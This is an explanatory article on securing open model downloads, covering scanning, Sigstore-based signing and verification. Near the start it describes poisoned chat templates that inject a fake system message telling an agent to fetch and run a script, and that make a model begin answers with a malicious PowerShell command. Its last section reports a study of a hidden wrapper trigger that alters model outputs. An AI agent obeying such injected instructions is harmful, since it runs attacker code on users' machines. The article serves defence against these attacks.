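A security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and reported in November 2026 that five GGUF models contained malicious templates (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Despite the report's title, the number of victims is unknown, because one person can download a model several times and downloading it was not enough to infect a computer.

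Two of the models came from an account named Mir2k, which offered them as "uncensored" versions that would refuse fewer requests. After its last tensor, each file had a Windows program that could give an attacker remote control of the computer. GGUF loaders read only the parts of the file that its tensor list describes, so they ignored the program and the model worked normally. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end.

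On November 26 the account changed the templates in both models. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user copied and ran this command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before that day contain the program but not the instruction. The two models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads.

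The other three came from an account named timdedid and contained no hidden program. When the user typed a common phrase, their templates inserted a fake system message that told an agent to download and run a script. An agent that could run commands without asking might have run the script before the user noticed.

Most of this comes from Düzgün alone, since the press reports largely repeat his findings. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) checked one of those findings. It found a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama, another site for sharing local models, where the listed digest matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's report. KIberblick did not download the model, so its check confirms that the file was still available but not what the file did. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. Düzgün's analysis is still the only first-hand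 evidence about the program in the Mir2k files.

Five models out of 3.27 million is very few, but a scan is more likely to find a template containing an instruction for an agent to run a script than one that makes some answers slightly wrong.

### What to check before loading

The safest approach is to download the files first, inspect them, and only then start the loading library. It should be a current version, which means at least 5.3.0 for Transformers and 0.38.0 for Diffusers. The download command should include the hash of a particular commit:

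```
hf download author/model --revision COMMIT_HASH --local-dir model
```

Without a hash, the command downloads the newest commit, which the owner can change at any time. Pinning a commit by its hash prevents the timing attacks and keeps later changes to the template from reaching the user unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the commit is harmless. Someone who had pinned an early commit of a Mir2k model would still have had the hidden program on disk.

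The user can then search the downloaded folder for anything that could make a library run code:

| What to look for | Where | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | all folders, including those of individual components | reject them unless the model needs them and someone has read them |
| `auto_map` | `config.json` | find the Python files it points to, which may be in another repository |
| `_attn_implementation_internal` | `config.json` | reject the model, since Transformers removes this entry from the configurations it writes |
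| `_target_` | settings files and the notes in safetensors headers | check that every value is a class the model needs |

Searching for Python files is particularly important with older versions of Diffusers, because they didn't check `trust_remote_code` for models in a local folder. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers recommend this search for anyone who can't update yet.

If a model comes with its own Python code, that code may be unnecessary because a newer version of Transformers may already include the architecture. Otherwise, someone has to read the code before turning on `trust_remote_code`. This can be a lot of work. The copy of Kimi K2.7 Code mentioned earlier has about 160 kB of Python, or several thousand lines. If the Python files are in a second repository, the user should pin a commit there too.

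To check the template in a GGUF file, the user can extract `tokenizer.chat_template` and compare it line by line with the original publisher's `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`. Comparing only the results for a few test conversations would miss a hidden condition. Some differences are harmless, because publishers correct their templates after release and converters adapt them to other programs. The user should be able to explain each difference and be especially suspicious of a condition that checks for particular words in a message. A GGUF file can contain several templates, all of which need checking. It is often simpler to have llama.cpp load the publisher's template from a separate file instead of using the one in the GGUF file.

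A user can find hidden data at the end of a GGUF file by calculating how long the file should be. Suppose the tensor data starts at byte 4,096 and the last tensor ends 10,000 bytes later. The file should be 14,096 bytes long, or 14,112 if the program that wrote it padded it with zeros to the next multiple of 32. Anything beyond that is suspicious, even if a virus scanner doesn't recognize it. For example, one of the Mir2k programs was compressed, which hid the usual signs of a Windows program.

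Düzgün has published a free tool, `gguf-radar`, that checks for extra data and suspicious templates. It can also write a clean copy with the same weights. If the extra data is a program, it is better to delete the model, since there is little reason to trust weights from someone who hid malware beside them.

Finally, the process that loads the model should run in isolation, as when converting a pickle. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) also recommends restricting outgoing network connections. A process whose files are already on disk usually needs none. A server that has to download models should be able to read from Hugging Face but not write to it, because the program JFrog found included its own token for uploading stolen data.

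Isolation offers less protection against a template that steers an agent, because the agent can misuse any tool or file it can access. An agent that runs a downloaded model should have access only to what its task requires and ask the user before running a command.

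## Signing a model

Inspecting a model's files shows a user what they contain, but not whether the publisher released them in that form. Publishers can sign the files so that users can check this. Software distributors have signed packages for decades, and the main standard for signing models copies much of what they do.

### What models take from software packages

Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, uses one signature to protect all of them. It publishes indexes that list the digest of every package, and a short file named `Release` that lists the digests of the indexes. Debian signs only `Release`. Debian's public keys come with the installation, so a user's computer can check the signature, then the index's digest, and finally the package's digest. If someone alters a package on a mirror, the last check fails.

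This works because one organization vouches for everything. Registries such as PyPI, where anyone can publish Python packages, have many thousands of unrelated authors, and users can't be expected to find and check a separate public key for each. PyPI therefore added attestations, which are signed statements about a file (Ingram, 2024, *PyPI now supports digital attestations*). On PyPI, an attestation ties a package to the automated job that published it, such as a workflow named `release.yml` in a particular GitHub repository (PyPI, *Attestation internals*). Users can then notice if a later release comes from a different repository or has no attestation. npm, the JavaScript registry, has a similar system.

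PyPI could already identify the job that uploaded a package, because the job had to present a login token. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI couldn't publish the token because it is secret, and that if PyPI published only the information in the token, users would have to trust PyPI to report it honestly. Sigstore solves this by exchanging the token for a public certificate that anyone can check. According to Willison, in *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, roughly 20,000 packages could have attestations by default because their authors already used the standard publishing tool on GitHub.

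Model publishers can use both ideas, a signed list of digests and a signature tied to a login. But models differ from packages in several ways:

- **Size.** Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) puts a typical operating-system image at no more than about 6 GB. Hugging Face allowed single files of up to 50 GB at the time, and a model can have dozens of files.
- **No single build.** Other developers can often repeat a software build and compare the results. Few can afford to repeat the training of a large model, and a second run would usually produce slightly different weights. Other people then fine-tune or convert the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) mentions production models with dozens of contributing parties.
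- **Frequent re-uploads.** PyPI doesn't let an author replace a released file with another of the same name. On a model hub, publishers often do this, as OpenAI did with the chat template of *gpt-oss-20b*.

Red Hat considers two simpler ways of signing a model. A publisher could sign the whole model as one block of data, but would have to hash many gigabytes again after correcting one line of a configuration file. The publisher could instead sign every file separately, but an attacker could combine the new weights with an old, faulty template, and both signatures would still be valid.

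Signing one list of all the files prevents such mixing. Correcting one file changes the list, so the publisher must sign it again, but could reuse the digests of the unchanged weights. Users can also check only the files they need. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of a repository that offers the same weights as both safetensors and pickle.

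### Signing with a login

The usual weakness of digital signatures is the private key. The publisher has to store it for years, and anyone who copies it can sign in the publisher's name. Sigstore offers a method called keyless signing. It does use a private key, but only for a few moments:

1. The signing tool computes the digests of the model's files and writes them into a statement.
2. The publisher logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider returns a token, a short signed message that confirms the publisher's email address. An automated job gets a token from the platform it runs on.
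3. The tool creates a new pair of keys in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, a signed document that links the email address to the public key. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
5. The tool signs the statement with the private key.
6. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns the time and a proof that the entry is in the log.
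7. The tool saves the signature, certificate and proof in one file and discards the private key.

The tool finishes hashing before it requests the certificate, so the certificate's ten-minute lifetime is enough even if a large model takes an hour to hash.

A user can still check the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, because the time in the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

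The proof from the log can be short because Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. Suppose the log contains entries A, B, C and D. Rekor hashes each one, then hashes the digests of A and B together, does the same with C and D, and hashes those two results to get a root digest, which it signs. To prove that C is in the log, Rekor supplies the digest of D and the joint digest of A and B. The user's software hashes C, repeats the later hashing steps with these two digests, and should get the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 digests. Rekor's operators can't remove or alter an old entry without changing the root, and anyone who saved an earlier root can detect this.

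A user who relies on a keyless signature has to trust several parties:

| Party | What it has to do | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Login provider | give a token only to the owner of the account | someone else signs in the publisher's name |
| Fulcio | issue a certificate only for a valid token | someone gets a certificate for an address they don't control |
| Rekor | keep every entry, show everyone the same log and record the correct time | a forged signature stays hidden, or an expired certificate appears valid |
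| Publisher | protect the account and watch the log | an attacker signs models and nobody notices |
| User's software | contain Sigstore's genuine public keys | the user accepts a forged certificate or log entry |

The table omits the hub because it can't alter a signed model without the user's check failing. This protects only users who check the signature, though CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model. A hub could also remove the signature, or offer an old signed version with a known flaw. Debian puts an expiry date in some of its signed indexes to limit the second attack, but a model's signature usually has none.

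The log's main purpose is to make misuse visible. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the log helps with monitoring, so that a rogue insider can't release models as if the company had signed them. An insider with access to the company's signing identity can still sign models, but each signature leaves a public entry in the log. Someone has to check for these entries, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells publishers to monitor the log for their own identity.

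The log also makes honest signers' email addresses and signing times permanently public. For an automated job, the entry can identify the repository, the workflow and the exact commit. The model's weights don't appear in the log, but an entry might show that a company is preparing a release. A publisher can reduce the exposure by signing with a shared address. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to expect `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, which doesn't identify an employee. A company can also run its own private copy of Sigstore.

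### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Sigstore was designed for software, and adapting it to models took about a year. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the project within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of the `model-signing` software on April 4, 2025. On June 25, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) published the file format as a separate standard so that other developers could write compatible tools. On September 29, CoSAI approved its guidance, which recommends OMS.

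That recommendation isn't independent, because Mihai Maruseac of Google leads the OMS project and is also one of the guidance's editors. Several existing formats could store a list of digests, including SPDX, which many companies use to list software components, but CoSAI says it preferred OMS because the others all do more than a model signature needs.

An OMS signature is a single file, usually named `model.sig`, in which each layer contains the one before it:

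| Layer, from the inside out | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Manifest | the path and digest of every file in the model |
| in-toto statement | the manifest, the settings used for hashing, and one root digest for the whole model |
| DSSE envelope | the statement and the signature over it |
| Sigstore bundle | the envelope and what a user needs to check it, such as a certificate and a log entry |

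in-toto is an open format for statements about how people make and distribute software. DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, keeps a document and its signature together.

The signature file sits next to the model and doesn't change any of the other files, so the same method works for safetensors, GGUF, pickle and future formats. CoSAI considered putting the signature inside each model file, but the developers would have had to adapt every format separately.

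The tool uses SHA-256 by default and makes one digest for each file. It can also divide large files into 1 GB pieces and hash several at once, which takes less time but produces a longer manifest. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* says a later version could hash individual tensors.

### Signing three small files

A directory, `demo`, contains three very short files, none of which ends with a line break. The third isn't a working safetensors file, but this doesn't affect signing because the tool doesn't interpret the files.

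| File | Contents | SHA-256 digest begins with |
|---|---|---|
| `chat_template.jinja` | `hello` | `2cf24dba` |
| `config.json` | `{}` | `44136fa3` |
| `model.safetensors` | `abc` | `ba7816bf` |

The publisher signs the directory with one command:

```
model_signing sign demo --signature model.sig
```

The tool sorts the files by name and computes the three digests. Each digest has 32 bytes, so together they make 96 bytes, which the tool hashes again to get the root digest. Other documents can then refer to the whole model by this one value. In shortened form, the statement looks like this:

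```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "demo", "digest": {"sha256": "ROOT DIGEST"}}],
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes", ".github", ".gitignore", "model.sig"]
    },
    "resources": [
      {"name": "chat_template.jinja", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "2cf24dba..."},
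      {"name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "44136fa3..."},
      {"name": "model.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "ba7816bf..."}
    ]
  }
}
```

Before signing, the tool adds a short prefix with the type and length of the statement. The prefix begins with `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json`, where 28 is the number of characters in the type's name. Because the signature covers this prefix, an attacker can't present the same signed bytes as a different kind of document.

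Suppose someone capitalizes the first letter of the template, so that it contains `Hello`. According to hsiangjenli's tutorial *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, the verifier first checks the signature on the statement. This succeeds because `model.sig` hasn't changed. It then reads the hashing settings from the statement, hashes the three files again, and compares the results with the list. The template's digest now begins with `185f8db3` instead of `2cf24dba`, so verification fails. The root digest no longer matches either.

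The attacker could try to hide the change by editing the statement as well:

| What the attacker does | Signature on the statement | Digests of the files | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes the template | valid | one doesn't match | the publisher |
| also puts the new digests in the statement | invalid | all match | the publisher, according to the old certificate |
| also signs the new statement with another account | valid | all match | the attacker |

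In the last case, only the signer's identity gives the attack away, so the user has to know which identity to expect.

Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat signed IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleted `config.json`, and got the error "Signature mismatch". The wording is a little misleading, because the signature was still valid but the files no longer matched the manifest.

### Files that the signature leaves out

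The `ignore_paths` entry lists files and folders that the tool skipped. By default, the tool skips those that Git, a version-control system, uses for its own records. The signature file also has to be on the list, because it can't contain its own digest. A publisher can add others, such as `README.md`, the example in Sigstore's documentation.

An attacker can change anything on this list without invalidating the signature. Listing a descriptive page does little harm, but a chat template or a Python file should never be listed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* observes that open hubs treat templates and configuration files as code that can change at any time. Publishers may therefore be tempted to list files they expect to edit. Signing again after each edit takes more work but keeps these files protected. An auditor can read the list in the signed statement to see what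 the publisher left unprotected.

The tool also stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file. Such a link could point to data outside the model's directory, which a recipient wouldn't have. The publisher can allow links, but should first check where each one points.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends. If the publisher signs only at upload, an insider could alter the weights between training and upload, and the signature would cover the altered version. A second signature at publication is still useful because many training runs produce checkpoints that nobody intends to publish, and the second signature shows that the publisher meant to release this one.

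### Choosing a key

OMS uses the same manifest and file format for every type of key, so the publisher can choose a method that fits the organization and switch later without changing the rest of the process.

| Method | What the user needs | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | the publisher's public key | simple; works without the internet; leaves no public record | the user has to get the key safely; the publisher has to store it and replace it everywhere if it leaks |
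| Organization's certificate | the organization's root certificate | one root covers many teams and keys; fits the rules that large companies already have | the organization has to run or pay for a certificate authority; individual keys can still leak |
| Keyless signing | the expected identity and login provider | no key to store; the log exposes misuse | depends on Sigstore and the login account; makes the signer's identity public |

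A bare key suits a small group whose members can exchange the public key in person, or a laboratory whose machines have no internet connection. The publisher creates a pair of elliptic-curve keys (a newer kind than RSA) with a program such as OpenSSL, saves them as `key.priv` and `key.pub`, and signs the model with the private one:

```
model_signing sign key demo --private_key key.priv --signature model.sig
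```

The publisher then keeps `key.priv` secret and gives `key.pub` to users by some route other than the model's own repository.

If an organization signs with certificates, users install its root certificate once. The organization can then issue a separate key to each team and replace any of those keys without users having to do anything. A publisher who uses a bare key or a certificate can keep the private key in a hardware device, which signs data but never releases the key. Someone who breaks into the publisher's computer may be able to use the device, but can't copy the key and sign models elsewhere.

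Sigstore recommends keyless signing by default, which is probably right for open models. Hobbyists and small research groups rarely have a safe place to store a key for years, but most have an account with one of the three login providers. The public log is a drawback for a model that a company uses only internally, so a certificate or a private copy of Sigstore fits better.

CoSAI argues for short-lived certificates using the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose customers received malicious updates in 2020. The example doesn't quite fit, because the attackers altered the software while SolarWinds was building it, and the company then signed the result with its own key. The signature would have been just as valid with a certificate that lasted ten minutes.

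### How long hashing takes

Hashing the files takes nearly all the time, since the signature itself covers only a short statement. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each has 140 GB of data, which takes 140 seconds to hash at 1 GB per second. The user must hash the files again to check the signature, and a company that checks the model each time a server starts must repeat the hashing at every start.

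Hashing speed depends on the processor, the hash function and the disk. *Sentry*, by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University, reports that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model that took up 8.6 GB in their tests. That is about 330 MB per second, and at that speed a 140 GB model would take seven minutes. Many current processors have special instructions for SHA-256 and are much faster. Memory isn't a problem because a hash function can process a file in small pieces, and Sigstore's tool reads 1 MB at a time by default. Red Hat writes that checking one signature over a whole model means loading all of it into memory, but this isn't necessary.

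Gan and Ghodsi wanted to make hashing fast enough to check a model every time it loads, so they moved the work to the GPU, which has thousands of small processors. An ordinary hash function can't use them well because each step needs the result of the one before. Their system, Sentry, cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them all at the same time, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree like the one in Sigstore's log.

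PyTorch scatters a model's tensors across the GPU's memory, so the researchers tried three ways of hashing them. Copying all the tensors into one continuous area first was simple, but it doubled the memory needed, to more than 17 GB for GPT2-XL. Hashing each layer separately gave a digest for every layer, which helps if someone later changes only some layers, but it was usually the slowest method. The best method used a table of the tensors' addresses to hash the tensors in place, and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

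With this third method, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 was 11 to 269 times faster than a 64-core AMD Threadripper CPU. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function for which the CPU has no special instructions. With SHA-256, the OMS default, the A6000 was at most 30 times faster, and a more powerful A100 reached 52 times on GPT2-XL. Creating the signature added about nine milliseconds.

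Even these figures probably overstate the gain for someone who uses OMS. The baseline software passed the whole model through one hash function from start to finish, using only one of the 64 cores. OMS can hash 1 GB pieces on several cores at once. A 140 GB model has at least 140 such pieces, enough to occupy every core, so disk speed would probably become the limit. A fast disk that reads 7 GB per second would need 20 seconds to read the files. The largest model tested was also only 8.6 GB. A 140 GB model wouldn't fit on the 48 GB card used in the tests and would have to be divided among several.

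Sentry's advantage is that it checks the weights after they have reached the GPU. If a program checks files on disk and loads them later, an attacker with access to the disk could change them in between. Some servers also copy data from disk straight to the GPU, bypassing the CPU's memory, so a check on the CPU would require an extra copy. But Sentry hashes tensors, not files, so its digests don't match those in an OMS manifest and don't cover the chat template, the configuration or any Python code. A server that used Sentry would still need to check those files separately.

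### Signing statements about training data

A digest can identify a dataset as well as a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue for using it this way in *Position*, the version of their supply-chain paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They are concerned that someone may replace a finished model, but also that its publisher may have used a vulnerable version of a framework, or trained on poisoned data or data it had no right to use. Developers of open-source software faced similar problems and built Sigstore to make their supply chains more transparent. Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that model publishers should use it too, to sign their models and to prove facts about their datasets.

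The case for signing models is strong because a signature lets users detect a replaced file. Google (2025) claims more broadly that signing could prevent most attacks on a model between training and use. This holds for changes made after signing, but if the training data was poisoned, the publisher signs a model that is already harmful.

Signed statements about data could help here, but they are harder to make convincing. A publisher could arrange a million documents in a Merkle tree and sign the root. The publisher could later prove that a particular document was in the dataset by revealing about 20 digests, without showing the other documents. If the tree is in alphabetical order, the publisher could also prove that a document is absent by revealing the two adjacent entries it would fall between. But neither proof shows that the publisher trained the model on this dataset and nothing else,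 so a dishonest publisher could leave the pirated books out of the tree and still train on them.

CoSAI accepts this limit and treats every signature as a claim by a named party. It distinguishes claims about integrity ("this model has this digest"), provenance ("I made this model from these inputs by this process") and other properties, such as a test score. The user first decides whether to trust the signer and then checks the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, and users can stop trusting that party. This gives a well-known company a reason to be truthful but has much less effect on someone who can open a new account in a few minutes.

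OMS currently supports only the first kind of claim, but the format has room for more. CoSAI hopes that publishers will eventually sign model cards and training records. *From Model to Trust*, a conference talk by Maruseac (2025), proposed a single manifest for models, datasets and related files. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, a company could then search for every model trained on it before using any of them. The search would find only models whose publishers had signed this information in a compatible form. In *Signing the Future*, an OpenSSF interview from July 2026, Maruseac was still looking for contributors to help bring different signature formats together.

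Datasets are also technically harder to sign than finished models, because people add and remove examples, combine data from several sources, and shuffle it during training. Sentry uses a lattice hash, in which the digest of a dataset is the sum of the digests of its parts. Suppose three examples have the digests 9, 12 and 3, and every sum starts again from 0 after 15. The total is 24, which leaves 8. If someone replaces the second example with one whose digest is 5, Sentry can compute the new total as 8 − 12 + 5 = 1 without hashing the other two examples again. Shuffling the examples doesn't change the total, because the digests can be added in any order.

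In Sentry's tests with small batches, checking the data took 13% of the time needed to prepare a set of images, compared with 41% on the CPU. For a set of texts, it took 5%, compared with 76% on the CPU. The method needs more scrutiny before anyone relies on it, because an attacker may be able to find altered examples whose digests add up to the same total. Long digests make this impractical, but Sentry shortens its lattice digests to 64 bytes. Those in Folly, the Facebook software library whose design Sentry follows, have at least 2,048.

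## Verifying a signature before loading

A signature protects users only if they check it and know who should have made it. A fake OpenAI model showed in May 2026 why the signer's identity matters. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text, in late April. A repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` then appeared on Hugging Face with a nearly identical description, including the link to OpenAI's documentation.

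The impostor's only change to the description was an instruction to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that on Windows this script used a function called `_verify_checksum_integrity` to fetch a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Those numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-made patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

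The impostor could have signed these files. Anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can get a genuine certificate from Sigstore, and the digests would have matched because the files were exactly what the impostor had published. Only the name in the certificate would have been wrong. A tool that reported "valid signature" without checking the name would have made the fake look more trustworthy.

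### Finding out who should have signed

To verify a keyless signature with Sigstore's tool, the user specifies the expected identity, usually an email address, and the login provider that confirmed it. The user needs both because a certificate for `release@example.com` is only as reliable as the provider's check that the person logging in owns that address.

The user should get this information somewhere other than the download page, because an impostor can write anything there. IBM, for example, gives the expected address for its Granite models on its own website, but many people download the models from Hugging Face. An attacker who compromised only the Hugging Face repository couldn't change the address on IBM's site. Other good sources are a contract or an earlier release that the user has already verified.

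NVIDIA signs models with its own certificate instead of a login. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download this certificate from NGC, which also delivers the models. Checking the signature would detect a change made on a mirror, but an attacker who controlled NGC itself could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users can reduce this risk by saving the certificate, comparing it with a copy that someone else downloaded earlier, and using the saved one from then on.

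Sigstore has not made identifying the right signer much easier than older systems did. PGP, a program from the 1990s for signing email and software, is notorious for making it hard to find the right person's key. *Best practices for signature verifcation* (Josefsson, 2026) suggests that PGP may have this reputation because its developers tried to solve the problem, while the makers of newer tools gave up on it. That is a little harsh on Sigstore, since an email address is easier to recognize than a key. But users still have to know which address is right, and many might wrongly trust `openai-release@example.com`.

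A company that uses many models should record the answers in a policy, with a narrow entry for each model. If an automated job signs the model, the entry should specify the repository and the workflow, because a rule that accepts any job in the organization would also accept an intern's test job.

The signer may also be someone other than the model's author. NVIDIA's article shows a "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid NVIDIA signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA released the files, but the user still has to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right ones from Meta.

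### The procedure

1. Write down the expected signer.
2. Download one particular commit, including `model.sig`, into an empty folder without loading anything.
3. Run the verification tool with the expected identity.
4. Make sure the folder contains every file in the manifest and no others.
5. Read the signed statement to see which model it describes and which files the publisher left out.
6. Load the model from this folder, with the network disconnected.

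For the three-file `demo` directory from the signing example, the third step could be:

```
model_signing verify demo \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity release@example.com \
  --identity_provider https://accounts.google.com
```

Some versions of the tool spell the last option with a hyphen. The tool uses Sigstore's public keys to confirm that Fulcio issued the certificate, and compares the certificate's identity and provider with those the user entered. It checks the proof that the signature is in the log, and checks that the log recorded the signature during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Then it checks the statement and the files' digests, as in the signing example. A company with a private copy of Sigstore has to give the tool a configuration file with its own keys, as the tool's PyPI page describes.

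The list of files matters as much as the digests. If someone adds a file called `None.py` to a signed image model, every signed file is still intact, but the old versions of Diffusers described earlier would import and run the new file. Removing a file can be just as harmful. If a release contains both safetensors and pickle files, an attacker can delete the safetensors file so that the library falls back to the pickle. A user who wants to be certain can copy only the files in the manifest to a new folder and load the model from there. This also leaves behind anything hidden in a folder that the tool skips, such as `.github`.

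A common mistake is to verify a folder and then load the model by its name on the hub. The library may then download the files again, and nobody has checked the new copy. The user should instead give the library the path of the verified folder. Disconnecting from the network also stops the library from fetching Python code that `auto_map` points to in a second repository, which the signature doesn't cover. If other people or programs can write to the folder, the user should make it read-only before the check so that they can't change a file between verification and loading.

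### What a failed check means

Many failures have harmless causes, but the user can't tell at first. Until there is an explanation, the model should stay unloaded.

| What the user finds | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | the publisher doesn't sign, or someone deleted the signature | reject the model if the publisher normally signs; otherwise treat it as unsigned |
| A different signer | an impostor, a copy by someone else, or a publisher that has changed its account | reject it unless the publisher confirms the change on its own site |
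| A certificate from an unknown authority | a forgery, a private copy of Sigstore, or an outdated tool | update the tool; get any private keys directly from the organization |
| No valid log entry, or a time outside the certificate's validity | a forgery, or a signature made with an expired certificate | reject the model and tell the publisher |
| An invalid signature on the statement | someone edited the statement, or the download damaged it | download `model.sig` again; reject the model if the error returns |
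| A digest that doesn't match | an altered file, a damaged download, or a placeholder in place of a large file | download the file again from the publisher; report the mismatch if it remains |
| A missing file | an incomplete download, or deletion by an attacker | download the full release again |
| An extra file | an addition by an attacker, or a file that a program on the user's computer created | find out where it came from and verify a clean copy without it |
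| Everything matches, but the name or version is wrong | someone substituted another model or an older release by the same signer | reject the model |
| The tool crashes or can't reach a service it needs | a technical fault, or an attacker who caused one | treat it as a failed check |

Placeholder files are a frequent cause of mismatched digests. Git stores large files separately and puts a short text file in place of each one until the user downloads it. IBM therefore tells users to download the tensor files before verifying. It also tells them to make sure they haven't added, removed or changed anything in the folder.

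Copying the name from the certificate into the command is not a safe way to fix an identity mismatch, because the check would then pass for any signer, including an impostor.

### Names that change hands

A user can also get the wrong model after typing the right name. When someone deletes their Hugging Face account, anyone can take its name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) investigated what an attacker could do with such a name.

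If the old owner deleted the account, downloads fail until someone registers the name again, so users have a chance to notice the problem. The problem is harder to notice if the owner first moved the models to another account, perhaps after a company takeover, because Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one and programs continue to work. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's model.

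The researchers tried this on two cloud services that can run Hugging Face models for their customers, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. Deploying the models gave them access to the environments that ran them. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited permissions, and the researchers removed their code afterwards.

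Google has scanned for orphaned models every day since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks those models from being deployed. But the researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register, and they wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

Pinning a commit by its hash protects against an attacker who has taken a publisher's old name on the hub. If the attacker uploads a different model, the old commit isn't there and the download fails. If the attacker uploads the original history as well, the user gets the original files. A signature also helps, because the attacker doesn't have the publisher's login.

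That protection could disappear if the hub account becomes the identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle in which the hub confirms who uploaded a model and signs it with that person's hub identity. If the identity contained only the account's name, a later owner of the name could make matching signatures. Hubs can prevent this by never reissuing names, or by including a permanent account number in the certificate and having users check it.

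### Signing on behalf of the registry

An attacker can exploit an organization's use of both a private registry and a public one. Suppose a company keeps version 1.4 of `acme/support-model` on its own server, and an attacker publishes version 9.0 under the same name on a public hub. Some package managers look in both places and choose the higher version number. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan used this trick, called dependency confusion, against software packages at Apple, Microsoft and more than 30 other organizations.

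Alan McCann's *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* proposes that registries sign what they distribute. The publisher would sign a package, and the registry would check that signature and the publisher's right to use the name before adding its own signature. Users would record the fingerprint (a digest of the public key) of the registry they expect for each group of names. Their software would then reject a copy of `acme/support-model` from anywhere but Acme's registry, even if that copy had the highest version number. None of the eight package systems McCann compared does all of this. Microsoft's NuGet comes closest, but it doesn't require the registry's signature or check it by default.

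McCann's proof that the attack has a probability of zero offers little reassurance because it assumes that nobody can steal the registry's key and doesn't properly address an attacker who edits the user's settings to replace the recorded fingerprint. McCann therefore recommends keeping the fingerprints in a separate protected file. The design also wouldn't have stopped the Privacy Filter impostor, who used a new name and the normal upload process, so the hub would have signed that upload too. The design is most useful to companies that mix internal and public models. So far, McCann has built it only for his own platform, which distributes software packages, not large weight files.

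### Files outside the signature

A valid signature may cover only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, an August 2026 paper by Arif, Lou and Zheng, tests what happens when a publisher signs the weights but not the wrapper, the script that prepares the model's input and processes its output.

In one attack, a malicious developer takes a genuine model and leaves the weights unchanged, but adds a hidden marker to the wrapper and two digests to the settings file. When the wrapper runs, it uses a secret key to compute a digest of its marker, hashes its own text, and compares each result with the corresponding digest in the settings file. If both match, it alters the model's answer, in most tests by adding a visible banner. Someone who inspects only the settings file sees two meaningless strings, and nothing in the wrapper shows which values would trigger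 the change.

The researchers tried this on fifteen models, and in all 75 combinations of model and test condition the wrapper made the decision it should have. They also measured how often the altered result was still visible in the final output. For the five main models, the results were:

| Model | No defense | Only the weights signed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 91% | 76% |
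| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 82% |

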